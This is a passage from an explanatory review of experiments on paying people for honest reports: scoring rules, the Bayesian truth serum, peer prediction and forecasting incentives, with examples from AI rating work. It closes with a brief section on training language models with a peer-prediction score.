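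When the students answered alone, they showed little sign of center bias. For a jar with 12 red marbles out of 20, 96.6 percent of individuals under the binarized rule correctly reported 60 percent, compared with 92.1 percent of those given no details. For a fair coin, the group given no details did better, with 93.7 percent correct compared with 84.8 percent. Healy and Kagel conclude that withholding the details is harmless but unnecessary, and that most errors come from confusion.

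The conversations mostly support them. Under the binarized rule, 18 of 61 pairs experimented with the payoff calculator or departed from a belief they had stated, compared with 5 of 61 with the price list. Most of this happened on hard questions or questions of opinion. In an example from Healy and Kagel's earlier slides, two students with no idea of the average score on a quiz settled on 50 because they thought it gave them "the best shot". They may have been hedging, but 50 is also a reasonable answer for people who have no idea.

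These results conflict less directly with the Pittsburgh experiment than they seem to. A known probability of 60 percent is already near the center, so it leaves little room for center bias, which in Pittsburgh was stronger at 20 and 80 percent than at 30 and 70. Healy and Kagel also ran an online study modeled on the Pittsburgh task, and its results depended on the interface. They suspect that the Pittsburgh slider encouraged inexact answers and that the screen displayed the probability too small. But the students who were given no details used the same slider and did much better. The interface can explain the difference between those groups only if it made the payment numbers more distracting, in which case the numbers still mattered.

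In another experiment, Healy and Kagel set 60 students' chances of winning with the linear formula from the chemistry example, which rewards exaggeration. They did not tell the students which report was best. Reporting 100 percent for the jar would have raised a student's chance of winning from 52 to 60 percent, but 89.8 percent of individuals and all 30 pairs reported 60 percent. Most people had either ignored the incentive or preferred to tell the truth. High accuracy under the binarized rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule caused it.

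### Evidence from other rules and other participants

In a *Replication Report* on the 2022 article, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the center bias. This makes it less likely that the original analysis contained an error, but it can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

Danz and colleagues found a similar effect with the older quadratic rule, which pays in money. In an online experiment, false reports rose from 25.6 to 39.2 percent when students saw the incentives, and the effect was again largest away from 50 percent. In their 2024 review, they conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honesty. According to the review's *Data and Code*, its figures draw on four experiments, including the 2022 study, so it is not wholly independent confirmation.

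*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule and the BDM mechanism with asking online participants without any reward for accuracy. Both mechanisms took participants more time and effort and made their reports less accurate, with larger and more systematic errors under the binarized rule. This goes beyond the Pittsburgh result because the comparison is with no incentive at all.

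Being good with probabilities helped people under the BDM mechanism but not under the binarized rule. According to a summary from the economists' research network, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, participants who found the BDM mechanism difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate. The binarized rule had no such effect, perhaps because effort helps more when the best choice is easier to see. Under the BDM mechanism, a person can compare two bets at a time, while the binarized rule requires combining two chances of winning, weighted by the odds. The BDM mechanism has this advantage despite weaker incentives. For someone who believes the probability is 80 percent, reporting 70 lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point under the BDM mechanism and by a full point under the binarized rule.

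### When incentives help

Much earlier evidence favors paying for accuracy. Danz and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which incentive-compatible rules outperformed other payment rules, and others in which paying people worked better than not paying them. Healy and Kagel list two earlier comparisons of the quadratic rule with no incentive. One found no difference, and the other found that the rule did better.

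The benefit depends partly on how researchers measure it. Surveying laboratory studies in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) note that beliefs reported under proper scoring rules predict people's later actions better than unpaid reports do, but are about as accurate as unpaid reports when compared with the objective truth. These incentives may therefore help a researcher who wants to explain people's choices, though they would do little for one who needs correct probabilities.

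Burdea and Woon's own experiment also found some benefits from incentives. They assigned 470 online workers to a flat fee, the BDM mechanism or the binarized rule. Average accuracy on known probabilities was the same in all three groups, but less educated workers were more accurate with incentives. The workers also judged whether statements were true, such as whether more Americans worked in coal than in solar power. On these questions, workers paid a flat fee gave the most answers of exactly 50 percent, and workers under the binarized rule gave the fewest.

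This result points the opposite way from center bias, but both can occur because people answer 50 percent for different reasons. Some haven't thought about the question, and a reward for accuracy may persuade them to think. Others have seen a table of payoffs and like the guaranteed 75 percent chance of the prize. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. When the answer is already on the screen, thinking harder adds little, and the payoffs are mainly a distraction. Incentives could help more with a judgment that takes work, such as whether an AI system's chemistry answer is correct. Task differences don't explain everything, though, since the 2026 study by two of the same economists found that incentives made reports of known probabilities worse, while this one found no average effect.

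### Whether to withhold the numbers

The Pittsburgh evidence suggests that a researcher who only wants accurate reports should leave out the numerical details of the incentives. Danz and colleagues acknowledge this but find it uncomfortable, because an incentive-compatible mechanism is supposed to make people tell the truth through its incentives. The group with no details knew only that $8 was at stake and that accuracy gave the best chance of winning it, and only one of the 60 students later asked how the payment worked.

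About 70 percent of the earlier binarized-rule studies that Danz and colleagues reviewed gave participants some numerical information about the incentives. Healy and Kagel recommend a compromise in which participants read about a price list in the instructions and learn that honesty is best, but see no payoff details while they answer.

Danz and colleagues prefer asking for less precise beliefs with simpler incentives. If a researcher only needs to know which of several outcomes a person thinks most likely, the person can name one and earn a prize if it happens. If the researcher needs to know whether a belief exceeds 30 percent, asking that directly may be better than asking for an exact probability. These questions give less detail, but a wrong answer can reduce the participant's chance of winning by noticeably more than the one percentage point that separates reporting 0.8 from reporting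 0.7.

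## The Bayesian truth serum: saying that honesty pays without explaining why

In the Pittsburgh experiment, every group heard that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, and the students who heard little else reported most truthfully. Researchers who use the *Bayesian truth serum* usually give respondents only this kind of assurance. Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the mechanism in *Science* in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as what a person likes, believes or has done.

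### How the rule scores an answer

Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what percentage of people will choose each option. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for answer k as log(x/y), where x is the share of respondents who chose k and y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k (the nth root of the product of n predictions). The full rule adds a second score for the predictions, which is highest when they match the actual shares.

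Suppose a company asks raters whether an AI system's reply sounds condescending. Everyone knows that either 40 percent or 10 percent of raters find such replies condescending, and that the two cases are equally likely. A rater who finds the reply condescending can treat this reaction as evidence that it is common. By Bayes' rule, that rater gives the 40 percent case a probability of 0.8 and predicts that 34 percent of raters will say yes. A rater who doesn't find it condescending gives the 40 percent case a probability of 0.4 and predicts 22 percent. If everyone is honest, the answers score as follows, using natural logarithms:

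| Share who find the reply condescending | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| 10% | −0.83 | 0.16 |

The rater who finds the reply condescending expects to be in the minority, so they would expect to earn more by saying no if the company paid people for matching the majority. Under the truth serum, that rater expects to score 0.17 for yes and −0.12 for no. A rater who doesn't find the reply condescending expects 0.02 for no and −0.33 for yes. Both do best by answering honestly because each expects the rest of the group to underestimate how many people share their view.

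The calculation assumes that all raters start with the same beliefs and revise them in the same way, so that people with the same opinion make the same prediction. It also assumes that the group is large enough that one answer does not affect the shares, and that everyone else is honest. Real surveys are unlikely to meet these conditions. Weaver and Prelec doubt that people have any belief about a question before they have their own opinion, and they note that predictions vary considerably among respondents who share an opinion. The truth serum also has dishonest equilibria, as do many similar mechanisms.

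The rule's central idea, that people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, has better support. In a 1977 experiment, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates of how many others would do so than students who were not.

### Why respondents hear a promise instead of a formula

A respondent who understood the logarithm would still have to work through the argument about other people's predictions to see why honesty is the best strategy. According to Lehmann, Prelec suggested that researchers leave the rule unexplained and assure respondents that truthful answers maximize their rewards. Weaver and Prelec add that explaining the details might confuse people or encourage them to game the system.

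Researchers therefore rely on authority. Weaver and Prelec told participants that an MIT professor had recently invented the scoring method, that *Science* had published it, and that people who tell the truth score higher overall. Most experiments on the truth serum are really tests of this "intimidation method", because the participants know nothing else about the rule.

### Claiming to recognize invented names

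In their first experiment, Weaver and Prelec gave 133 people a list of 72 names and terms and asked which ones they recognized. A third of the items were made up, so claims to recognize those were false. One group heard the assurance that honesty pays and learned that the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores would earn $25 each. In the control group, the researchers only asked for honesty, and a random third would earn $25. Two more groups had the same conditions but also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. A second experiment, with 117 students and 60 items, paid by the item, offered 25 cents for each claim of recognition, and showed participants their earnings after each answer.

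| Group | Invented items claimed, first experiment | Real items claimed, first experiment | Invented items claimed, second experiment | Real items claimed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 58% | 24% | 58% |
| Control, paid per claim | 42% | 71% | 55% | 77% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 57% | 13% | 54% |
| Truth serum, paid per claim | 14% | 57% | 16% | 56% |

The assurance alone can explain the first experiment's results, because participants saw no scores until they had finished. The assurance had its largest effect on people the researchers were paying to exaggerate. Participants who heard it also spent almost a minute longer on the survey, so they may have been more careful as well as more candid.

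Some of the improvement may have come from caution. In the second experiment, one of the largest drops in claimed recognition was for "capacitance", which Weaver and Prelec list as an invented term although it is a real electrical one. Claims to recognize Vicente Fox, a former president of Mexico, fell by 19 percentage points. People who half remember a name may deny knowing it after hearing that their answers will be scored for honesty. False claims can also be honest mistakes. More than half of the truth-serum group claimed to recognize "interjunction", probably because it looks like "interjection".

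A promise to be honest was much less effective than the truth serum. In another experiment, 70 participants all earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognize. Those who had signed an oath claimed to recognize 52 percent of the invented items, compared with 21 percent under the truth serum. But the truth-serum group also saw its scores, so the experiment compared an oath with a combination of assurance, payment and feedback.

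### Votes to give money away

People are known to promise more money in surveys about public goods than they actually give. Weaver and Prelec had 114 people vote on whether to donate $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds arts projects. When the majority's decision was binding, 44 percent voted to donate. When the vote was hypothetical, 76 percent did. When the vote was hypothetical but included the assurance and truth-serum scoring, 47 percent did.

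Weaver and Prelec conclude that the truth serum eliminated the bias. But the groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 or even 20 points between the binding vote and the truth-serum vote. The cause is also uncertain. Participants in the truth-serum group, unlike those in the ordinary hypothetical group, predicted how others would vote, and making the prediction might itself have led them to reconsider.

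People could not have learned from the payments to vote against the donation, because there was only one vote and so no earlier score. The assurance was followed by fewer votes for the donation, even though those votes turned out to earn more (a score of 0.35, versus −0.10 for a vote against).

A similar experiment had a weaker result. Barrage and Lee (2010), in *A penny for your thoughts*, told students what the truth serum was for but not the theory behind it, a format they call "faith-based". Lehmann reports that, averaged over votes on two public goods, 40 percent voted to donate when the money was real, 81 percent when it was hypothetical, and 66 percent when it was hypothetical and students had been told about the truth serum. More than half of the gap between hypothetical and real votes therefore remained. Telling students beforehand that people tend to overstate their generosity worked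 equally well and required no scoring rule.

### Coins, dice and content ratings

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues used much larger samples in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). They asked 3,854 online workers to flip a coin five times and report the results, with a one-cent bonus for each head. Honest reports should be about half tails. Workers in the control group reported 43 percent tails. Workers who were told that an algorithm would assess their honesty, and that the top third of scores would earn 50 cents, reported 47 percent. The announcement removed a little over half of the apparent cheating.

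A second experiment asked about 3,000 workers to report dice rolls and paid more for higher ones. One group heard the assurance, and another heard it and also saw the current score next to each possible answer. Both groups reported more honestly than the control group, but adding the scores made no significant difference. To test whether the prospect of more money explained the improvement, Frank and colleagues raised flat pay by the same expected amount, and this did not make workers more honest. They acknowledge that the improvement from the assurance alone may be due only to the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty.

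Visible scores did change answers in Frank and colleagues' third experiment, which asked workers to name their own pay for a 20-question quiz on state capitals. More workers chose 80 cents when they could see the scores, and fewer chose 50 cents. Frank and colleagues interpret this shift as better information about what the work is worth. But it could equally come from workers looking at the scores before answering and picking the price with the best one. Nobody knows the honest distribution of prices, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

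Coin flips and dice rolls are also odd subjects for a mechanism meant to elicit private opinions. Everyone already knows how often a fair coin lands heads, and as Lehmann notes, the workers didn't need to flip one.

Content rating is closer to the work that AI developers pay for. Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared many ways of motivating online workers to analyze content. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the truth serum and a financial penalty for disagreeing with other workers worked best, while social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect. Horton and Shaw's *Epistemic Crowdsourcing* lists a treatment that only told workers someone would review their answers. If that was among the ineffective social treatments, as seems likely, a vague sense of being checked is not enough to explain the truth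 serum's success. The promise of money for honesty might explain it, or the need to think about how others would answer, which the truth serum shares with the disagreement penalty.

### When the assurance did nothing, or the wrong thing

Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), tried to separate these ingredients. They asked 706 people in Britain how far they agreed with seven statements on subjects such as torture, free choice and determinism. One group received ordinary pay and another the full truth serum. A third could earn a bonus for unspecified "quality", and a fourth made a prediction alongside each answer but could earn no bonus. In an earlier study by Schoenegger, the truth serum had changed the answers to four of the seven statements. This time it did not significantly change the answers to any of them, although one result narrowly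 missed the strict threshold of 0.007 (p = 0.007006). Predictions without a bonus changed the answers to one statement.

Few people have a reason to lie about determinism, so the control group may already have answered honestly, leaving the assurance nothing to correct. The results in *Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) fit this explanation. Truth-serum incentives had no effect on ordinary questions about health and well-being. But when the researchers preselected an answer, which draws people toward it, the incentives reduced that bias in the well-being questions.

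The prediction task cannot explain the result of an experiment on sensitive opinions, because all groups made predictions. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people about ten statements on topics such as sexism and age. They expected the truth serum to make people more willing to agree with the unflattering statements, but agreement was about a third of a standard deviation lower.

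Neville and Williams suggest that participants who knew a system was scoring their answers may have tried to give the answers the researchers wanted. If so, the message that stops people from claiming to know unfamiliar names could also make them hide their opinions. But the researchers may also have misjudged which answers were unflattering. One statement was that younger people are usually more productive at work, and a thoughtful person might honestly disagree. Without a known true answer, it can be hard to tell whether the message made people more or less honest.

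### Learning from scores without an assurance

In all the experiments so far, participants paid by the truth serum were told that honesty or quality would earn them money. Weaver and Prelec removed that message in their third experiment. Twenty-seven people worked through the same 60 names and terms as in the second experiment. Weaver and Prelec told them only that their earnings would depend on their own responses and those of earlier participants, and did not ask them to be honest. After each answer, the participants saw what they had earned.

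Over the whole list, participants claimed to recognize 19 percent of the invented items, compared with 24 percent in the second experiment's control group and 13 percent in its truth-serum group. They became less likely to claim to recognize an invented item the later it appeared, while their claims to recognize real items did not fall significantly. In the last quarter of the list, they claimed to recognize fewer invented items than either of those groups, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant. Tiredness is unlikely to have caused the decline, since the control group had shown no such trend.

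This is the best evidence that people can respond to a rule that nobody has explained or vouched for, but the experiment was small, its statistical result was modest, and its comparison groups came from an earlier study. Participants also had an easier task than the truth serum normally involves. They made no predictions, and their payments came from a fixed table of scores based on the second experiment, so no one's pay depended on whether the others in the experiment were honest. They could do well by noticing that claiming to know an unfamiliar name cost them money. Some may have concluded that the list contained traps, which would make them careful with this list but not necessarily honest in another survey.

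The second experiment offers some support. Among participants who heard the assurance but also earned 25 cents per claim, the chance of claiming an invented item fell by about 0.3 percentage points with each successive item, or 18 points over the whole list. They may have started by testing whether exaggeration paid and found that it didn't.

Feedback had the opposite effect in Pittsburgh, perhaps partly because the penalties there were smaller. A small misreport cost the students too little to notice in a few rounds, whereas false claims about invented names brought large and frequent losses. Unlike the Pittsburgh students, participants in the second experiment also saw what the other answer would have paid.

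### Whether the assurance is honest

The assurance that honesty pays is true only under conditions the researcher can't guarantee. In the example of the condescending reply, honesty has the highest expected score if the other raters are honest too. Lehmann therefore calls the assurance potentially deceptive, and cites a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues in which honest respondents did not maximize their expected rewards.

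In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, whether honesty earned a higher score depended on how the other participants answered. In the group that heard the assurance that honesty pays and was not paid per claim, claiming to recognize an invented item scored −0.99 on average and denying it scored 0.34. Weaver and Prelec also calculated what the scores would have been in the group that earned 10 cents per claim and heard no assurance. There, claiming to recognize an invented item would have scored 0.23 and denying it 0.08, so paying those people by the truth serum would have rewarded false claims. The assurance was accurate in the first group partly because people believed it and answered honestly.

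The assurance can still harm respondents, even though it becomes true when people trust it. The researcher learns whether it was true only after the survey, and if it wasn't, respondents earn less for having trusted it. It would be more honest to say that truthful people earned more on average in an earlier survey, if the researcher has checked this.

The wording of the instructions also matters. Weaver and Prelec told participants that they were "most likely" to maximize their earnings by being truthful. Frank and colleagues described "an algorithm for detecting truth telling", which overstates what the formula does. A low score on a single question may mean only that an honest person holds an unexpectedly rare opinion. Scores added up over many questions are more informative. Across Weaver and Prelec's 60 items, people with lower totals tended to have claimed more inventions (a correlation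 of −0.60). Even so, Frank and colleagues' description comes close to the *bogus pipeline*, in which psychologists attach people to a fake lie detector, a deception that Weaver and Prelec consider ethically objectionable.

Lehmann warns that if researchers use the assurance too often, respondents may learn that it isn't quite true and stop trusting instructions in general. None of these experiments told participants how the rule worked and then invited them back, so we don't know how much trust would be lost. Barrage and Lee found that the assurance made only women and inexperienced respondents more honest, which may be because experienced respondents had already learned to discount such promises.

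Neville and Williams tried to build trust by paying one group its first bonuses halfway through the survey. This made no detectable difference, perhaps because participants already believed they would be paid. Early payment could show only that the researchers pay the bonuses they promise. To find out whether honesty had earned those bonuses, participants would have needed to compare their answers with their pay, as people who rate for the same company every week can do.

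## Paying raters for agreeing with or predicting other raters

The Bayesian truth serum scores answers with a formula that few respondents could follow. Other *peer prediction* mechanisms, which also pay raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports, can be much simpler. Some fit in a four-cell table, so experimenters can show people exactly what each answer will earn and see how they use that knowledge. A company would need such a mechanism only for questions whose answers it doesn't know. When it knows some of the answers, it can mix those tasks in with the ordinary ones as *golden questions*.

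### Paying for a match

The simplest approach, called *output agreement*, is to pay two people if they give the same answer. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, in which two players labeled the same picture and scored if their labels matched. To prevent collusion, the game banned some words and paired players at random for each picture.

A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should still type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Raters can have the same reason to withhold an opinion. In the earlier example, a rater who found the reply condescending expected 34 percent of the others to agree. If the company pays $1 for matching another rater who answers honestly, the first rater expects to earn 34 cents by saying yes and 66 cents by saying no. A rater who didn't find the reply condescending expects to earn 78 cents by saying no.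 Both kinds of rater do best by saying no, so the company learns nothing about the reply.

Output agreement therefore rewards people for guessing the majority's answer. It rewards honesty only if people expect their own opinion to be the most common one.

### Setting the payments to make honesty pay

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a way around this. If the designer knows how a rater's own opinion should change their expectations about other raters, the designer can set a separate payment for each combination of answers so that honesty pays best. For instance, a match on a rare answer can pay more than a match on a common one.

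Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), explained such a mechanism with a story about Halloween. A group of children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A, where 20 percent of the candies are M&M's, or type B, where 70 percent are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one candy and then tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, and pays each child by comparing their claim with that of another child:

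| Child's claim | Other child claims M&M's | Other child claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If a child gets M&M's, the probability that the house is type B rises from 50 to 78 percent by Bayes' rule, which makes it 59 percent likely that another child also got M&M's. If the other children are honest, claiming M&M's pays an average of 0.59 × $1.50 + 0.41 × $0.10, or 92 cents, while claiming gummy bears pays 67 cents. If a child gets gummy bears, the chance that another child has M&M's is 34 percent, so an honest claim pays 90 cents on average and a false one pays 57 cents. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays 91 cents on average.

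But if every child claims M&M's, whatever they received, each earns $1.50, and a child who switched to gummy bears would earn only 30 cents. This is also an equilibrium, and it pays much better than honesty. Everyone claiming gummy bears is a third equilibrium, which pays $1.20, and in both cases the clown learns nothing about what the children received.

Changing the four amounts can't solve this problem. Getting one kind of candy makes a child think others are more likely to have that kind, so honesty can be best for both kinds of candy only if a match pays at least as much as a mismatch, whatever the other child claims. The most any child can earn is then the higher of the two payments for a match. Children who all give the better-paid answer earn that amount every time, while honest children sometimes mismatch and can't earn more on average. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting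 Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that in peer prediction generally, the honest equilibrium typically doesn't have the highest expected payoff.

### What players did when they could see the payments

Gao and colleagues had online workers play this game, mostly for 20 rounds with the same partners. Players received $1 plus their average reward per round. Before playing, they went through an 11-page tutorial and had three attempts to score at least 80 percent on a quiz. Of those who tried the quiz, 79 percent passed. Players could see the payment table and a summary of the others' earlier claims, but they couldn't communicate.

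The researchers tested the payment table above and then three other rules, each designed after seeing earlier results. One was a form of output agreement that paid $1.50 for any match and 10 cents for a mismatch. The other two compared each player's claim with those of three others, which makes it possible for players to earn more by being honest than by all giving the same answer.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that settled on a dishonest pattern | Games that settled on honesty |
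|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table above | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Equal pay for any match | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, identical claims unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| Four players, identical claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

Under the first rule, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout the game, and another third began doing so during it. Players earned an average of $1.13 per round, well above the 91 cents for honesty. When both kinds of match paid the same, many groups settled on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. In the exit survey, players said they had done this deliberately. They understood the payments well enough to see that they could earn more as a group by being dishonest.

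The four-player rules mostly prevented this coordination, but only 16 to 20 percent of players were honest throughout. Under the first of these rules, more than half made claims nearly unrelated to their candy, perhaps because they were experimenting or couldn't work out the more complicated table. Under the second, 26 percent were always claiming M&M's by the end, although players would earn only 15 cents each if their whole group did this. This may still have been a sensible choice, because if the other three players claim M&M's half the time at random, claiming M&M's pays 63 cents on average and claiming gummy bears pays 42.5 cents. Honesty was the best strategy only if the other players were honest.

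In a comparison group, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents per round. Two-thirds of them reported honestly in every round, even though they had nothing to gain by it. The payments designed to encourage honesty led to less honest reporting than this flat pay did.

Several features of the experiment made peer prediction look worse than it might elsewhere. Honesty took no effort, since players only had to repeat what was on the screen. Lehmann points out that this favors flat pay, whose weakness is that it gives nobody a reason to work for information. Players also played repeatedly with the same partners, which made it easy to coordinate. A company could avoid this by changing the partners. The instructions stressed that players could claim either candy, which may have removed some people's reluctance to lie. And because the flat-pay group played alone, the groups differed both in how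 they were paid and in whether they could see and imitate others.

### Betting on how others will answer

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, tested a different rule, *peer betting*, under more favorable conditions. The organizer announces the share of people it expects to answer yes to a question. Someone who answers yes gains if the actual share is higher than announced and loses if it is lower. The reverse applies to someone who answers no.

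Suppose the company expects 25 percent of raters to find the AI system's reply condescending and pays one cent per percentage point. A rater who finds it condescending predicts 34 percent and expects to gain 9 cents by saying yes. A rater who doesn't find it condescending predicts 22 percent and expects to gain 3 cents by saying no. Both expect to earn the most by answering honestly, even though the first rater expects to be in the minority. If everyone gives the same answer, the organizer cancels the bets and nobody gains. This removes the reward for unanimous lying that spoiled the candy game, but if even one rater in 100 said no, the other 99 would gain 74 cents each by saying yes.

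In the first experiment, 210 American students had to pick one box from each pair they were asked about. The boxes contained yellow and blue balls, and one box in each pair was the "actual" one. Before picking, students could see a ball from the actual box if they counted the zeros in a grid of digits. One group received a flat fee. Another gained 20 pence for each correct pick and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. The third group bet on how many others would choose the same box. The researchers explained the payments in full, and each student answered a quiz question about them and received feedback with an example.

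Students in the betting group did the counting task 14 to 16 percentage points more often than those on a flat fee. This estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 27 points. Paying for accuracy raised the rate by 23 points, but that is possible only when the organizer knows the answer. The extra effort was the only clear benefit, because students who had seen a ball usually picked the box it pointed to, with or without an incentive to do so.

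Baillon and colleagues then tested whether betting made answers more honest. In the fall of 2020, they asked students in Britain whether they had been in situations that went against Covid-19 guidance during the previous week, such as standing too close to someone in a line. Each bet was on how the new share of yes answers would compare with the previous week's share. People who made these bets admitted to the situations 8 to 11 percentage points more often than people on a flat fee. Showing people the previous week's share without a bet had no significant effect, so seeing that number alone doesn't explain the result. But when students were asked whether a situation had occurred at least twice, betting made no difference.

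Nobody knows which answers were true. The increase may be due to candor, but some people may have bet on yes because they expected the share to rise, whatever they had done themselves. Response times are also inconclusive. In the first week, people who bet took longer to answer than those on a flat fee, which suggests they were trying harder to remember, but there was no clear difference in the second week.

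Participants in both this research and the candy game received careful explanations, so a difference in understanding is unlikely to explain the opposite results. Unlike the candy game's players, the students had to work to get their information, did not play repeatedly with the same few partners, and earned nothing for unanimous answers. These differences suggest that explaining a rule helps when honesty is the most profitable strategy people can find, and can backfire when they can find a more profitable one.

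### Predicting skilled forecasters

When the other raters are known to be good at the task, guessing their answers is close to guessing the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) use this idea in *Reciprocal Scoring* for forecasts that nobody can check, such as what would have happened under a policy that a government didn't adopt. They divide skilled forecasters into two teams and reward each person for being close to the other team's median forecast.

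This scheme also has dishonest equilibria. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics in the next century. They could all say zero, or all give a number from a quick internet search. Karger and colleagues argue that these equilibria disappear if everyone knows both that at least one forecaster will do careful research and that careful research leads to the same number. The others can then win only by doing the research too.

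Forecasters may also hold back information they think the other team lacks. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

To test the scheme, the researchers asked people online to forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of expert "superforecasters" would win $100 each. In a second group, the same prizes would go to the five people closest to the actual outcomes, and in a control group the five winners would be chosen at random. The researchers gave an intuitive explanation of both scoring methods. The analysis covers 1,284 participants, after the researchers excluded 195, partly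 for failing comprehension and attention checks.

The group predicting the experts was about as accurate as the group predicting the outcomes, and both were more accurate than the control group. Their median scores on the main measure were −0.52, −0.53 and −0.34 respectively, in units of the control group's standard deviation, where lower is better. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group predicting the experts did slightly worse than the group predicting the outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61) but better than the control group (−0.32).

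As Lehmann observes, these participants were predicting a separate panel of experts rather than one another. They probably trusted the experts to be close to the truth. If so, their best strategy was to aim for accuracy, which they would also have done if they had missed the difference between the two scoring methods. The experiment is good evidence for paying people to match trusted experts, but weaker evidence about groups of equals, who might coordinate as the candy players did.

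### Markets that settle on their own price

A similar doubt applies to the urn experiment in *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), where markets that paid out their own closing price were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Because payouts in such a market didn't depend on the truth, a trader could profit by pushing the price in either direction, as long as it stayed there until closing. Yet matched markets of the two kinds followed more similar price paths than markets paired at random.

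Ahlstrom-Vij takes this as support for the "face-value hypothesis" that traders come to treat the question as if the truth will settle the market, because they expect others to do the same. But since so few participants passed the comprehension check, many may have missed how this market differed from one settled by the truth. Experienced traders with more money at stake might also behave differently.

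Theorists have proposed rules that don't rely on such a convention. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, present a market mechanism that is incentive compatible even though nobody observes the outcome. Incentive compatibility doesn't guarantee that traders would recognize the incentives.

### Why prizes for top scorers can reward dishonesty

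In the forecasting experiment, only the five best forecasters won a prize. Several of the truth-serum experiments likewise paid only the top third of scorers. Proofs that honesty is an equilibrium usually show that it gives the highest average score, which is enough if pay rises in proportion to the score. But someone competing for a top prize wants the best chance of a very high score, even if their average score is lower.

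*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong under a rule called the peer truth serum. The rule pays a rater only for matching another rater's answer, and the payment is one point divided by the share of people expected to give that answer. For the condescending reply, where the company expects 25 percent to say yes, a match on yes earns 4 points and a match on no earns 1.33.

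If the other raters are honest, an honest rater averages 1.12 points and a rater who always says yes averages 1 point. But if the company pays a bonus only for a score of 4, an honest rater earns it only when both raters find the reply condescending, which happens 8.5 percent of the time. A rater who always says yes earns it whenever the other rater says yes, which happens 25 percent of the time. Always saying yes is therefore almost three times as likely as honesty to earn the bonus, although honesty earns more points on average.

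Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter standard, *stochastically dominant truthfulness*. A mechanism meets it if, when the other raters are honest, a rater is at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by using any other strategy. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score, whether they are paid by the point or only above a cutoff. They found that no existing peer prediction mechanism meets this standard without strong assumptions about how raters' opinions are related.

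A simple fix is to let the score set a rater's chance of winning a fixed prize, as the binarized scoring rule does. Dividing the scores above by 4 gives the honest rater a 28 percent chance of winning and the rater who always says yes a 25 percent chance.

The repair makes pay depend much more on luck. After 100 independent questions, the honest rater's average score should be a little more than one standard deviation above that of a guesser who doesn't read the replies and says yes at random a quarter of the time. But if the company then holds a single lottery based on the average, the honest rater has a 28 percent chance of winning and the guesser has a 25 percent chance, a gap of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A rater could reasonably conclude that careful work hardly matters.

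Zhang and colleagues reduce this drawback by dividing the questions into groups, holding a lottery for each group and averaging the results. In this example, a separate lottery for every question would bring the gap back to about two-thirds of a standard deviation. For yes-or-no questions, they also propose *enforced agreement*, which fixes in advance how many yes and no answers will count. If a rater says yes too often, the mechanism changes enough of those answers, chosen at random, to no before checking for matches. This removes the reward for always giving the common answer and preserves more of the difference between careful and careless raters than the other methods that meet the standard.

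All these guarantees still hold only if the other raters are honest, so they don't rule out coordination like that in the candy game. The repairs also make the payment harder to explain. Raters who learn that a company may reverse some of their answers at random might well misunderstand why.

### Training a model on a peer prediction score

Developers can also apply peer prediction to AI systems, which may not need the scheme explained to them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, released in January 2026, describes a method in which two language models answer the same question. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the second model's answer before and after reading the first model's answer. The first model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If reading the first model's answer raises the estimate from 20 to 40 percent, the score is log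 2, or about 0.69.

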